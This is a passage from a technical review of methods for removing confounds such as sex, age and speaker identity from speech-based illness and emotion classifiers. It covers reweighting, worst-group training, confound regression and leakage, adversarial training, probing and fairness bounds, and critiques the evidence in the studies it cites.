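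They tested the method on text. In one experiment, they predicted whether Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles, and varied how strongly gender was correlated with city in the training and test data. When the correlation differed greatly between training and test data, the adjusted model was about 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. When the correlation was the same in both, the adjusted model was at most about 2 points less accurate. Downsampling matched the adjusted model on the Twitter data when the correlation changed greatly. On film reviews, it was about 10 points less accurate than the other methods, because one combination of class and confounder was rare and downsampling left little training data.

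*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) used the method on clinical notes from several institutions, which is similar to combining recordings from several clinics. The method generally made the classifier more robust, but the benefit depended on how the researchers represented the text and on which institution supplied more of the positive test examples.

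Back-door adjustment may suppress real signs of illness in speech, because it makes a model rely less on features that correlate with the confound, and some of those signs, such as jitter, also change with age. In *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, providing age during training hurt the boosted trees but not logistic regression, the model Landeiro and Culotta used.

### Training for the worst-off group

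Ordinary training minimises the average error over everyone, so a model can do well while failing a small group. Worst-group training, also known as group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell$ for the loss (a measure of error) and $P_g$ for the data from group $g$. *CTC-DRO* (2025), which applies the idea to speech recognition across languages, describes the usual algorithm. It gives each group a weight, then alternates between raising the weights of groups with high loss and adjusting the model to reduce the weighted loss.

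Whether worst-group training removes a shortcut depends on how the groups are defined. In the invented table, the shortcut "men are cases" is wrong for 27% of men and 22% of women, while the weak sign is wrong for 40% of both. If the groups are men and women, worst-group training selects the shortcut. If the groups are the four combinations of sex and label, it selects the sign, because the shortcut is wrong for every female case and every male control.

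A large neural network can memorise all its training examples, including those from small groups. Every group's training loss then falls close to zero, which leaves little difference between groups to correct. A common remedy is to add a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size, so that small groups keep their influence on training.

### What these methods did for emotion recognition

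There is little direct evidence on speech, and most of it concerns sex and emotion, not age and illness. The broadest comparison is *EMO-Debias*, in which Lin and colleagues tried 13 remedies on training data with a sex ratio of 1:20 within each emotion. The table shows results for classifiers based on WavLM. The gap is the typical difference in sensitivity between women and men across the emotions.

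| Training | MSP-Podcast, F1 | MSP-Podcast, gap | CREMA-D, F1 | CREMA-D, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Skewed data, no remedy | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Reweighting | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Downsampling | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Worst-group training | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Worst-group training with size penalty | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

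Reweighting more than halved the gap on MSP-Podcast and reduced it by over a third on CREMA-D, a corpus of acted speech. F1 stayed comparable to the uncorrected model's on CREMA-D but fell by 0.06 on MSP-Podcast, and by 0.05 there with a second speech model, XLSR. Lin and colleagues consider reweighting the best of the methods that use sex labels because it keeps F1 comparable, which is true only on CREMA-D.

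If relying on sex had hurt the classifier, removing that shortcut should have raised F1 on test data without the skew. The loss of statistical precision from reweighting may have outweighed any gain. The skewed MSP-Podcast training data contain 310 clips of contempt, only 14 of them from men, although men account for 85% of all the clips. Under the formula above, each of those 14 clips would count about 19 times, and the 310 clips would have an effective sample size of only about 19. Lin and colleagues say only that they based their weights on how frequent each sex was, so the exact figures may differ. Downsampling is even more wasteful, since at a ratio of 1:20 it discards about 90% of the clips.

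Worst-group training did not reduce the gap on MSP-Podcast. Lin and colleagues appear to have used the two sexes as the groups, instead of combinations of sex and emotion, which could explain why.

### Adding converted voices

Reweighting cannot supply angry women if the data contain almost none, but voice conversion can try to make them. This software changes a recording so that it seems to come from another speaker while keeping the words and, ideally, the emotion. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CO-VADA*, used it to enlarge the training data without needing to know anyone's sex:

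1. Train an emotion classifier briefly and stop once it reaches moderate accuracy. At that stage it has probably learned the easiest patterns, which may include shortcuts.
2. Within each emotion, rank the clips by the classifier's error. Assume that the easier half follows the dominant pattern, such as angry men, and that the harder half includes the exceptions.
3. Pair each easy clip with a random hard one, and convert the easy clip to the voice of the hard clip's speaker.
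4. Add the converted clips, with their original emotion labels, and train a new classifier.

On CREMA-D, with the same 1:20 skew, F1 was 0.651 before and 0.653 after, and the gap in sensitivity fell from 0.278 to 0.233. Most of the improvement came from the conversion itself. Converting randomly chosen pairs lowered the gap to 0.240, while giving hard clips more weight without conversion lowered it only to 0.259. The gap depended somewhat on the software, ranging from 0.223 to 0.244 across three converters. It fell from 0.279 to 0.229 for fear, but only from 0.277 to 0.270 for anger.

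Ordinary reweighting with known sex labels did better on the same corpus, with a gap of 0.17. CO-VADA's advantage is therefore that it works without sex labels. But on MSP-IMPROV, another emotion corpus, reweighting groups of speakers inferred from their embeddings, which also needs no sex labels, gave a higher F1 and a smaller gap than CO-VADA.

Using converted voices to detect illness would be riskier. The method assumes that conversion changes the speaker but preserves the evidence for the label. Roughness or breathiness may be a sign of disease, but conversion software may treat it as part of the speaker's identity and replace it. A patient's recording could then sound healthy but still be labelled "ill".

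### Subtracting the confound from each feature

Confound regression fits a separate linear regression for each acoustic feature $x_j$, with the confound $c$ as the predictor, and keeps only what the regression cannot explain:

$$x_j^{\text{new}} = x_j - (\hat{b}_{0j} + \hat{b}_{1j}\,c)$$

Researchers estimate the coefficients on the training speakers and then apply them to everyone. When the confound is sex and the feature is pitch, this amounts to subtracting the men's average from each man's pitch and the women's average from each woman's. Men and women then have the same average pitch, but pitch may still vary more in one sex than in the other, and combinations of features may still reveal a speaker's sex.

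The subtraction can also add information about the confound, because every new feature value is calculated from it. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Confound-leakage* by using the label itself as the confound. For example, a yes-or-no feature, coded 1 or 0, is almost useless if it is present in 50% of controls and 52% of cases. After subtraction, controls have values of 0.50 or −0.50, and cases have 0.48 or −0.52. A decision tree can use these small differences to separate the two groups perfectly, but a linear model cannot, because cases and controls alternate along the scale.

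Real confounds are less informative than the label itself, but they can also leak into the adjusted features. If the confound is depression, a decision tree may detect it from those features and use it to predict another diagnosis. Continuous features can leak too, especially if their distributions are skewed or have several peaks. For example, if one group's values form two clusters and the other's form one, subtracting each group's average can move the single cluster into the gap between the two, where a tree can easily isolate it.

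Hamdan and colleagues found such leakage in speech recordings of 126 people, half with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and half without. Their random forest used 6,016 features.

| Confounds subtracted | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Age, sex, education and depression score | 0.86 |
| Depression score only | 0.91 |
| Depression score only, with shuffled features | 0.84 |

For the last row, they shuffled each feature among the participants before subtracting the confound. Shuffled features contain no information about ADHD, so the AUC of 0.84 can come only from the depression score. That score had a correlation of 0.61 with the diagnosis, which corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.86 if scores are normally distributed. The forest had therefore recovered most of the information about the diagnosis in the depression score, which the subtraction was meant to remove.

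The usual precautions did not help. Hamdan and colleagues had estimated the coefficients only on training speakers. They also tried estimating them only on healthy people, to avoid subtracting effects of the illness itself, but the AUC with shuffled features still rose from 0.51 to 0.79.

A second speech study, on mental performance in healthy people, found a similar pattern. Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, recorded 231 German speakers and used 264 features to predict 66 test scores. After subtracting the effects of sex, age and education, they could predict only two scores reasonably well, both of them times on the Trail Making Test, in which people connect marks in a set order. The features explained 26% of the variation in the first score and about 21% in the second. Without the subtraction, the predictions were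 worse, although the model then had more information about age. Compared with results from shuffled features, the p-values were 0.200 for the first score and 0.017 for the second. The voice may therefore have contributed to predicting the second score, but this is weak evidence because the team tested 66 scores.

A rise in accuracy after subtraction can therefore be a sign of leakage, although removing irrelevant variation sometimes does make a signal clearer. The shuffling test helps to distinguish the two explanations. An above-chance score with shuffled features indicates leakage, but a score at chance does not rule it out. In one simulation, Hamdan and colleagues detected the leak only when they shuffled values within each confound group. They found no leakage with linear models, so logistic regression is a safer choice after subtraction than a random forest. Leakage in their simulations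 also grew with the number of features, which is a particular concern for speech, where feature sets often contain thousands of features.

Researchers cannot subtract the confound from the features when a neural network learns its own features from raw data. In *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead removed parts of the network. They trained one copy of a language model to detect dementia and another to detect the speaker's gender, found the internal weights that had changed most in both, and set those weights to zero in the dementia model. They worked with transcripts, so their evidence concerns wording, not sound.

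In their test, dementia was five times as common among men as among women in the training data, and this ratio was reversed in the test data. Removing 10% of the weights reduced the difference in false alarm rate between men and women from 0.23 to 0.03, while average precision fell from 0.83 to 0.80 (chance was 0.50). However, they drew 750 training, validation and test examples from 290 transcripts, so many were duplicates. They also tried a range of percentages before choosing which to highlight, which probably makes the trade-off look better than it would on new speakers.

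## Training a model to hide age, sex or speaker

Adversarial training changes the network so that its embedding carries as little information about the confound as possible. Unlike subtraction, it works with networks that learn their own features from raw audio. It requires a record of the confound for every training speaker, as reweighting does, but the trained model does not need one for new speakers.

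### How the training works

The network has an encoder, which turns a recording into an embedding, and two classifiers that receive that embedding. The label classifier predicts the condition, and the confound classifier predicts the confound, such as the speaker's sex.

```
                               ┌─→ label classifier ─→ label loss
audio ─→ encoder ─→ embedding ─┤
                               └─→ gradient reversal ─→ confound classifier ─→ confound loss
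```

1. The encoder computes embeddings for a batch of recordings.
2. Both classifiers make their predictions, and the software computes a loss for each.
3. The software adjusts each classifier to reduce that classifier's own loss.
4. It adjusts the encoder to reduce the label loss and increase the confound loss.

The encoder therefore minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_\text{total} = \mathcal{L}_\text{label} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_\text{confound}$$

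Jaiswal, Aldeneh and Mower Provost (2019), in *Controlling for Confounders in Multimodal Emotion Classification via Adversarial Learning*, describe the usual way to train a model to hide a confound. They put a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the confound classifier. The layer passes embeddings forward unchanged. During backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the loss, it multiplies the gradient of the confound loss by −λ before passing it to the encoder. Training therefore improves the classifier's ability to predict the confound while changing the encoder to make that prediction harder.

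λ sets how much the confound loss counts relative to the label loss. Suppose that raising one encoder weight lowers the label loss at a rate of 0.5 and the confound loss at a rate of 2, as might happen if the weight passes on pitch. The total loss, which is the label loss minus λ times the confound loss, then changes at a rate of −0.5 + 2λ. With λ = 0.1 the rate is −0.3, so training raises the weight and keeps the information. With λ = 1 the rate is +1.5, so training lowers the weight. The same calculation would apply to a weight that passes on jitter, which can reflect both age and illness.

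### Hiding the speaker in depression detection

In *A Step Towards Preserving Speakers' Identity While Detecting Depression Via Speaker Disentanglement*, Ravi, Wang and colleagues (2022) treated the speaker's identity as the confound. Their main aim was privacy, since an embedding that identifies a patient is risky to store or share. They tested on 35 people from DAIC-WOZ and 507 from CONVERGE, a collection of interviews with Mandarin-speaking women. None of these people were in the training data. Separability compares the distance between speakers' average embeddings with the variation within each speaker, so a lower figure means that speakers are harder to tell apart. The table gives results without and then with adversarial training.

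| Dataset | Input | λ | F1 | Speaker separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | Spectrogram | 0.000005 | 0.619 → 0.646 | 4.81 → 4.60 |
| | Raw audio | 0.000001 | 0.646 → 0.660 | 2.17 → 1.84 |
| | wav2vec 2.0 | 0.001 | 0.686 → 0.692 | 1.56 → 1.52 |
| CONVERGE | Spectrogram | 0.00005 | 0.879 → 0.890 | 42.66 → 40.61 |
| | Raw audio | 0.0002 | 0.829 → 0.857 | 302.3 → 74.64 |
| | XLSR | 0.0002 | 0.912 → 0.915 | 75.54 → 71.62 |

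F1 rose and separability fell in all six comparisons. The most persuasive result was for raw audio in CONVERGE, where separability fell by three quarters and the gain in F1 amounted to roughly 14 of the 507 women.

A year later, *Non-uniform Speaker Disentanglement For Depression Detection From Raw Speech Signals* (Wang, Ravi and Alwan, 2023) applied the reversed gradient more strongly to the early layers of the network than to the later ones. It used raw audio from DAIC-WOZ and the same split of 107 training and 35 test speakers. The error counts in the table follow from its published F1 scores.

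| Network | Adversarial training | F1 | Errors among 35 people | Speakers identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepAudioNet | None | 0.626 | 11 | 10.04% |
| | Equal in all layers | 0.683 | 10 | 8.91% |
| | Stronger in early layers | 0.709 | 9 | 8.05% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | None | 0.633 | 12 | 42.33% |
| | Equal in all layers | 0.709 | 9 | 9.38% |
| | Stronger in early layers | 0.735 | 8 | 4.68% |

Each of the three versions of ECAPA-TDNN correctly identified seven depressed people, so the improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. Hiding the speaker may have contributed little to it, because DepAudioNet's F1 rose almost as much while its speaker identification barely changed.

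### Whether the gains exceed chance

Neither depression paper reports how much F1 varies between training runs, but comparing them gives some idea. For DepAudioNet on raw audio without adversarial training, Ravi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.646 and Wang and colleagues report 0.626. With ordinary adversarial training, they report 0.660 and 0.683 respectively, although the λ values differ. Differences of about 0.02 between nearly identical experiments are larger than two of the three DAIC-WOZ gains in the 2022 paper and close to the third.

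The drop from 12 errors to 8 is larger, but it is still a difference of only four people. Even if the adversarial model corrected four errors and made no new ones, a 4–0 split in either direction would occur by chance one time in eight. Both teams also tried several values of λ and reported the best, and Wang and colleagues state that their results come from the validation set. The adversarial models therefore had an extra setting to tune on the same people used to score them.

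The values of λ are also so small that the speaker term should hardly change the encoder. A speaker classifier that guesses at random among 107 people has a loss of ln 107, or 4.67. With λ = 0.000005, hiding every speaker completely would therefore improve the objective by only about 0.00002. By comparison, guessing at random between two labels gives a label loss of 0.69.

A more important problem could be that the speaker classifier itself learns to be wrong. In a standard gradient reversal design, only the encoder receives the reversed gradient. The update rule in the 2023 paper applies it to every layer, apparently including the speaker classifier's own. If so, training can raise the speaker loss without limit by making the classifier confidently wrong, even if the embedding doesn't change.

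### Lung disease and a split with overlapping speakers

Yan, Simons and Urovi (2026) aimed for both privacy and accuracy in *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations*. They used Dutch recordings that patients with asthma or COPD made at home every day for three months. The two tasks were to tell exacerbations (periods of worse symptoms) from stable periods, and asthma exacerbations from COPD exacerbations. The table gives AUCs from the current version of the paper.

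| Task | Test speakers | Without adversarial training | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exacerbation or stable | Also in training data | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Exacerbation or stable | New | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Asthma or COPD | New | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The paper's first version gave more favourable results, with its abstract reporting a rise from 0.897 to 0.910 for exacerbations and from 0.674 to 0.793 for asthma against COPD. Its tables gave 0.647 and 0.739 for asthma against COPD, so the digits in the abstract were probably transposed. That version also tested exacerbations only on speakers who were in the training data. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* repeats the abstract's figures and describes the splits as speaker-independent, but only the split for asthma against COPD was.

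The results in the current version directly test whether adversarial training removes inflated accuracy. Having the same speakers in the training and test data appears to have added about 0.30 to the AUC for exacerbations. If hiding the speaker had removed that advantage, the AUC should have fallen from 0.90 towards 0.60, but it fell only to 0.89. Part of the 0.30 difference may have other causes. The speaker-independent test used fewer people, and because an exacerbation lasts for days or weeks, a random split puts recordings from the same episode in both the training and test data. Still, the result agrees with the DAIC-WOZ overlap experiment, where adversarial training also left most of the inflation in place. A speaker-independent split is therefore still needed when adversarial training is used.

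The depression studies could not have shown this, because their test speakers did not appear in the training data. Identity leakage had therefore not inflated their baseline scores, so a rise in F1 cannot be evidence that the leakage was removed. At most, it means that the model learned something that carried over better to new speakers.

The gain from 0.65 to 0.73 is hard to interpret, because the test data came from only five people, each with either asthma or COPD. They form at most six pairs of an asthma patient and a COPD patient. Yan and colleagues call the gain statistically significant, but having hundreds of recordings cannot make up for having so few patients.

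They also tried to separate asthma from COPD in 22 people from the Bridge2AI dataset. With adversarial training, the AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.92 in the current version, but only from 0.801 to 0.822 in the first. The published confidence interval for the 0.92 is 0.87 to 0.97. With 11 people in each group, an interval that counted each person as one observation would be more than twice as wide. Adversarial training barely changed how accurately speakers could be identified, so hiding identity better probably doesn't explain the gain.

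Yan and colleagues also used software to convert every recording to one person's voice. In the first version of the paper, this lowered a simpler classifier's AUC from 0.895 to 0.807 for exacerbations and from 0.618 to 0.457 for telling asthma from COPD. They interpret the drops as evidence that the classifier had relied on speaker traits. But the asthma and COPD test used new speakers, whom the classifier could not have recognised. Conversion may have removed group traits such as age, removed signs of the disease or, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, added artefacts.

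### Why hiding the speaker can leave age intact

A speaker classifier can perform almost at chance even when the encoder's output still reveals the speaker's age group, which is all that a shortcut based on age needs. Suppose the training data contain 50 older and 50 younger speakers, and the encoder reduces each recording to a single number, 1 for older and 0 for younger. That number gives the age group exactly, but a speaker classifier can only guess among the 50 people in the group. It will be right 2% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing among all 100.

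The training objective does little to make the encoder remove age. If age narrows 100 possible speakers to 50, removing it raises the speaker loss from ln 50 (3.91) to ln 100 (4.61), an increase of only 0.69. If the age group predicts the diagnosis correctly for 75% of people, using it lowers the label loss by 0.13, from 0.69 to 0.56. Removing age therefore improves the total only if λ, the weight on the speaker loss, is greater than 0.13/0.69, or about 0.19. The depression studies used values of 0.003 or less.

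An embedding that contained only the diagnosis would also narrow the choice to 50 speakers. The speaker classifier cannot distinguish a split by age from a split by diagnosis. A model can therefore hide identity and still detect illness, but for the same reason, hiding identity gives no protection against an age shortcut.

*Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic. It recommends matched evaluation for group differences and treats hiding identity as a remedy for a different problem. Conversely, a model that hides age can still recognise individuals, because two people of 70 have different voices.

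### Hiding sex and stress

Removing a group trait requires a confound classifier that predicts that trait. *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health* (Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari, 2024) used this method on sex, to try to make depression detection equally accurate for women and men. The study used 88 acoustic features from 107 DAIC-WOZ participants. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, produced new versions of the features. It was trained to keep information about depression and discard information about sex.

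Balanced accuracy was 52.8% for women and 49.9% for men with the original features, and 65.4% and 63.0% with the ten transformed features most strongly correlated with depression. The second result was the best compromise among 13 versions. Because there were only 17 depressed women and 14 depressed men, each of these figures has a standard error of about 7 or 8 points.

The improvement may have little to do with hiding sex. The original model had labelled only one woman and one man as depressed, so any change that made it label more people as depressed could have raised balanced accuracy. The autoencoder also learned from the depression labels, and the article does not state whether its training excluded the test participants. A fair comparison would use the same autoencoder, trained without the penalty for sex, as the baseline. In 10 of the 13 versions, the new model labelled significantly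 more men as depressed than actually were. Yang and colleagues did not test whether a classifier could still predict sex from the transformed features.

The same article examines race and ethnicity in a second dataset, where 30 people rated their anxiety about public speaking, but it does not try to hide either trait. Average ratings ranged from 41.6 among African American women to 56.8 among Hispanic men. When a linear regression predicted the ratings from pitch, loudness, jitter and shimmer, the average prediction for every group was between 50.0 and 51.9. The model had therefore not learned the group differences in the ratings, although the groups also differed in the acoustic features. The data include only three African American women, so the results are weak evidence about such a model's predictions for other speakers.

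Jaiswal and colleagues treated stress, a temporary state, as the confound in emotion recognition. They used 2,648 utterances from 28 students, recorded during final exams and again afterwards. Their networks predicted activation (how energetic a speaker sounds) and valence (how positive), each as low, medium or high. The table gives average recall for the models that used only audio, where chance is 0.333. The models were not trained on IEMOCAP.

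| Scale | Test data | Without adversarial training | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | New students | 0.611 | 0.572 |
| Activation | IEMOCAP | 0.419 | 0.448 |
| Valence | New students | 0.460 | 0.431 |
| Valence | IEMOCAP | 0.376 | 0.401 |

Accuracy fell within the original dataset and rose on a different one, as one would expect after removing a shortcut. Adversarial training scored higher in all eight comparisons on outside data, by 0.004 to 0.041, including those with models that used words and those on a third corpus. To test confounding shift directly, the team also trained models on some levels of stress and tested them on another, and adversarial training helped in 14 of 18 comparisons.

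This is better evidence of a shortcut than the depression studies provide, but it has gaps. Jaiswal and colleagues averaged the predictions from three training runs and do not report how much the runs differed. The benefit might also come from the penalty itself, since any penalty that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely might help on new data. Training the network to hide an irrelevant label, such as a random number for each session, would test that explanation. Every utterance in a session had the same stress label, so training the network to hide stress may also have removed traces of the recording session.

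### Why a failing confound classifier is weak evidence

During adversarial training, the confound classifier's accuracy often falls to chance. Jaiswal and colleagues required this on their validation data before accepting a model. But chance accuracy shows only that one classifier could not predict the confound when training stopped.

The information may remain in a form that the confound classifier cannot use. Suppose half the speakers are older, and an embedding contains two numbers that have the same sign for older speakers and opposite signs for younger ones. Each number is equally likely to be 1 or −1 in both age groups, so neither alone contains any information about age. The best linear rule would be right for only 75% of the speakers, and a logistic regression would give everyone a 50% probability of being older. But the product of the two numbers is always 1 for older speakers and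 −1 for younger ones. The confound classifier may also miss information because it is too small or lags behind an encoder that keeps changing. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* cites a 2018 study of text by Elazar and Goldberg, who found that adversarial training reduced the demographic information in an embedding but did not eliminate it. This showed the need to check embeddings with independent classifiers.

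Such a classifier is called a probe. The check works as follows:

1. Freeze the encoder and discard the confound classifier.
2. Compute embeddings, and divide the speakers into training and test groups for the probe. To test for speaker identity, use different recordings of the same people instead, ideally from different days.
3. Train a linear probe and a small neural network from scratch to predict the confound.
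4. Train the same probes on embeddings from a model without adversarial training, to confirm that they can find the confound when it is there.
5. Run the probes separately on cases and on controls.

The last step matters because the confound is correlated with the label. In the invented table of 200 people, most cases are men and most controls are women, so a probe could predict sex correctly for 75% of the speakers from an embedding that contained only the correct diagnosis. Among cases alone, that embedding would contain no information about sex. Because of this correlation, an encoder trained on the whole table could reduce the confound classifier to chance accuracy only by discarding the diagnosis as well. Training the confound classifier on controls alone avoids that conflict, but does not guarantee that the encoder hides sex among the cases.

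Wang and colleagues tested for speaker identity by training a classifier on embeddings from the ordinary model and applying it to embeddings from the adversarial models, without retraining it. A drop in this classifier's accuracy doesn't prove that speaker information was removed. For example, multiplying every number in an embedding by −1 loses no information, but a classifier trained on the original numbers would fail on the new ones. In their own analysis, with stronger reversal in the early layers, the old classifier's accuracy on the final embedding fell from 9.38% to 4.68%, but a direct measure of how well that embedding separated speakers rose slightly, from 0.664 to 0.688.

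### What fresh probes found for sex, age and accent

*Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* comes closest to the procedure above, although its model verifies speakers' identities rather than detecting illness. The encoder was trained on English recordings of 8,967 people, with separate confound classifiers for sex, three age groups and five accents. After training, new probes were used to test how well each trait could be predicted from the embeddings. The table gives their accuracy on test speakers.

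| Trait | Probe | Before | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Linear | 0.897 | 0.854 | 0.675 |
| | Neural network | 0.910 | 0.777 | 0.700 |
| Age group | Linear | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.374 |
| | Neural network | 0.448 | 0.466 | 0.473 |
| Accent | Linear | 0.263 | 0.225 | 0.159 |
| | Neural network | 0.303 | 0.412 | 0.411 |

The table leaves out the two weakest settings because their published figures for sex repeat the baseline results, which looks like a copying error.

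Adversarial training made sex much harder to predict from the embedding, but not age. The neural network predicted accent better after the training than before, although the linear probe did worse, so linear probes alone would have suggested that the method had hidden accent. The paper's explanation is that sex lies along one strong direction in the embedding, which gives the encoder a clear signal to remove, while age and accent are spread across many dimensions in more complex ways. Age was also hard to predict before adversarial training, so the encoder had little to remove.

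Accuracy is hard to interpret here because about 80% of the speakers were men. Always answering "male" would be right more often than the probes were at λ = 5. The probes probably gave extra weight to the rarer groups, in which case balanced accuracy would have been the right measure. The embedding also became much worse at its main task, deciding whether two recordings came from the same person. The AUC for that task was 0.83 at the weakest setting and 0.62 at the strongest, so part of the fall in accuracy for sex may reflect a general loss of information.

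The team repeated the experiment on 1,024 speakers from another dataset, and the results show how a probe can fail. Before adversarial training, the neural network probe predicted sex with an accuracy of 0.827. Afterwards, it scored 0.5343 in every run at every value of λ, while the linear probe still scored 0.618 at the lowest λ. A neural network can learn any rule that a linear probe can, so it should not do worse. Its identical scores suggest that it predicted the same sex for every speaker. With that probe alone, even the weakest adversarial training would seem to have removed almost all information about sex.

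## Checking whether removing the confound also removed the signal

A probe tests whether an embedding still contains the confound, but not whether it still contains signs of the illness. A network that turned every recording into a row of zeros would reduce any probe to chance, but it would also be unable to detect the illness. Accuracy usually falls after researchers remove a confound, and a single accuracy figure cannot show whether the classifier has lost its shortcut or genuine evidence of illness.

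In the invented table of 200 people, a model can use either or both of two cues, sex and a weak sign of illness that is right 60% of the time. The table below gives the AUC of four such models on three test sets. In the balanced set, half of the cases and half of the controls are men. In the reversed set, the proportions of men and women are swapped, so most cases are women.

| What the model uses | Original | Balanced | Reversed |
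|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and the sign | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Sex only | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The sign only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose the original model uses both the sign and sex. If removal succeeds, only the sign remains, and the AUC on the original data falls from 0.79 to 0.60. If removal instead destroys the sign and leaves sex, the AUC falls only to 0.75. A researcher who compared removal methods only on the original data would therefore choose the wrong one. On balanced data, successful removal raises the AUC from 0.55 to 0.60, while losing the sign lowers it to 0.50.

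### Damage to a model that never used the confound

A drop in accuracy after removing a confound does not prove that the model had relied on it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed this with text classifiers in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. One task was to decide whether a sentence contradicts another, with negation words such as "never" as the confound. Two others used tweets, with the author's gender or race as the confound. They trained each classifier only on examples with the same value of the confound, so it could not learn the shortcut. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged.

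They then applied null-space projection, which trains a linear probe to predict the confound, deletes the direction in the embedding that the probe uses, and repeats. Whenever the confound and the label were correlated in the data used for removal, the classifiers lost accuracy. The contradiction classifier fell to chance, and the two tweet classifiers fell below 60%.

Removing the confound damages the signal because the two are correlated. When most patients are men, a probe for sex also uses signs of illness, so deleting the direction it finds deletes part of that evidence. Kumar and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the embedding contains separate features that predict the confound perfectly. Adversarial training failed differently. On the contradiction task, it made a classifier that had not used the confound start using it.

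Speech researchers can run the same check by training a model on balanced speakers, applying the removal method using the original unbalanced data, and comparing the AUC on matched speakers before and after removal. A clear fall would mean the method had damaged the signal, because a model trained on balanced speakers would not have learned the shortcut.

Kumar and colleagues also propose a score for reliance on a confound. It uses only the people who contradict the pattern in the data, which in the invented table means the 20 female cases and 30 male controls:

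$$\psi = \left|1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the model on these people}}{\text{accuracy of a clean model on these people}}\right|$$

The rule "men are cases" gets all 50 wrong and scores 1, while the weak sign scores 0. Random guessing would score only 0.17, so a low score does not prove that a model detects anything, and the accuracies are needed too. The clean model is trained on one sex. For speech, training a separate clean model for each sex would be safer, since Parkinson's classifiers trained on men can fail on women and vice versa.

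### The lowest possible error when predictions ignore sex

A method that makes predictions independent of sex on unbalanced data must lose some accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, derived the minimum loss. Let $p_m$ and $p_w$ be the shares of men and women who are ill, and let $e_m$ and $e_w$ be the classifier's error rates for men and women. If predictions are independent of sex, the classifier labels the same share $q$ of each group as ill.

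Each wrong decision changes the number of people labelled ill by one. The error rate in a group must therefore be at least the difference between the share labelled ill and the share who are ill:

$$e_m \ge |p_m - q|, \qquad e_w \ge |p_w - q|$$

Adding the two gives

$$e_m + e_w \;\ge\; |p_m - q| + |q - p_w| \;\ge\; |p_m - p_w|$$

In the invented table, 80 of 110 men and 20 of 90 women are ill, so the error rates for men ($e_m$) and women ($e_w$) must sum to at least 0.727 − 0.222 = 0.505. At least one sex therefore has an error rate above 25%. Men are 55% of the group, so the overall error is $0.55e_m + 0.45e_w$. It is lowest when all the errors are on women, at 0.45 × 0.505 = 0.227, which limits accuracy to about 77%.

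A perfect test would label 73% of men and 22% of women as ill, so its results would not be independent of sex. A classifier whose results were independent of sex could be at most 77% accurate, barely above the 75% achieved by labelling every man ill and every woman healthy. To reach 77%, it would have to diagnose every man correctly and give about 45 healthy women a false alarm, so that it labelled women ill as often as men.

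The limit can be severe in real data. In the Bridge2AI comparison for dementia, all the Canadians were patients, while only about 2% of the Americans were. If predictions were independent of country, the error rates for the two countries would sum to at least 0.98.

When the illness is equally common in men and women, $p_m - p_w$ is zero and the minimum disappears. A perfect classifier then labels the same share of each sex as ill. Balanced data therefore allow a fair test of whether removing information about sex preserved the signal. If the training data are balanced or reweighted, a network also no longer has to discard information about the diagnosis to hide the speaker's sex.

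If the data cannot be balanced, requiring equalized odds avoids the problem. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) describes this requirement, under which sensitivity and the false alarm rate must each be the same in both groups. A perfect test meets it, and so does the weak sign, which flags 60% of cases and 40% of controls in each sex. The weak sign still labels 55% of men and 44% of women as ill, because a larger share of the men are ill. A method that requires predictions to be completely independent of sex would therefore penalise this real sign as well as the shortcut.

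### Changing the association between training and test

A balanced test measures performance when the confound is useless. The confounding-shift test goes further and makes the confound misleading, which exposes even a small reliance on it. When the confound is sex, researchers can describe the strength of the association by

$$\alpha = \frac{P(\text{ill} \mid \text{woman})}{P(\text{ill} \mid \text{man})}$$

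A value of 1 means balanced data. The invented table has α = 0.31, and swapping the sexes would give 1/0.31, or about 3.3.

*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* developed this measure for clinical notes from two sources, with the source in place of sex. Adapted to speech, the test works as follows:

1. Choose α for the training data. Fix the share of cases and the share of women, and use the same shares in every test set.
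2. From people who are not in the training data, draw test sets with a range of values of α, using each person at most once per set.
3. Score the same trained model on every test set.
4. Repeat with new random draws and plot the score against α.

The share of cases has to stay fixed because measures such as F1 and average precision change with it. Otherwise a change in score might have nothing to do with the confound.

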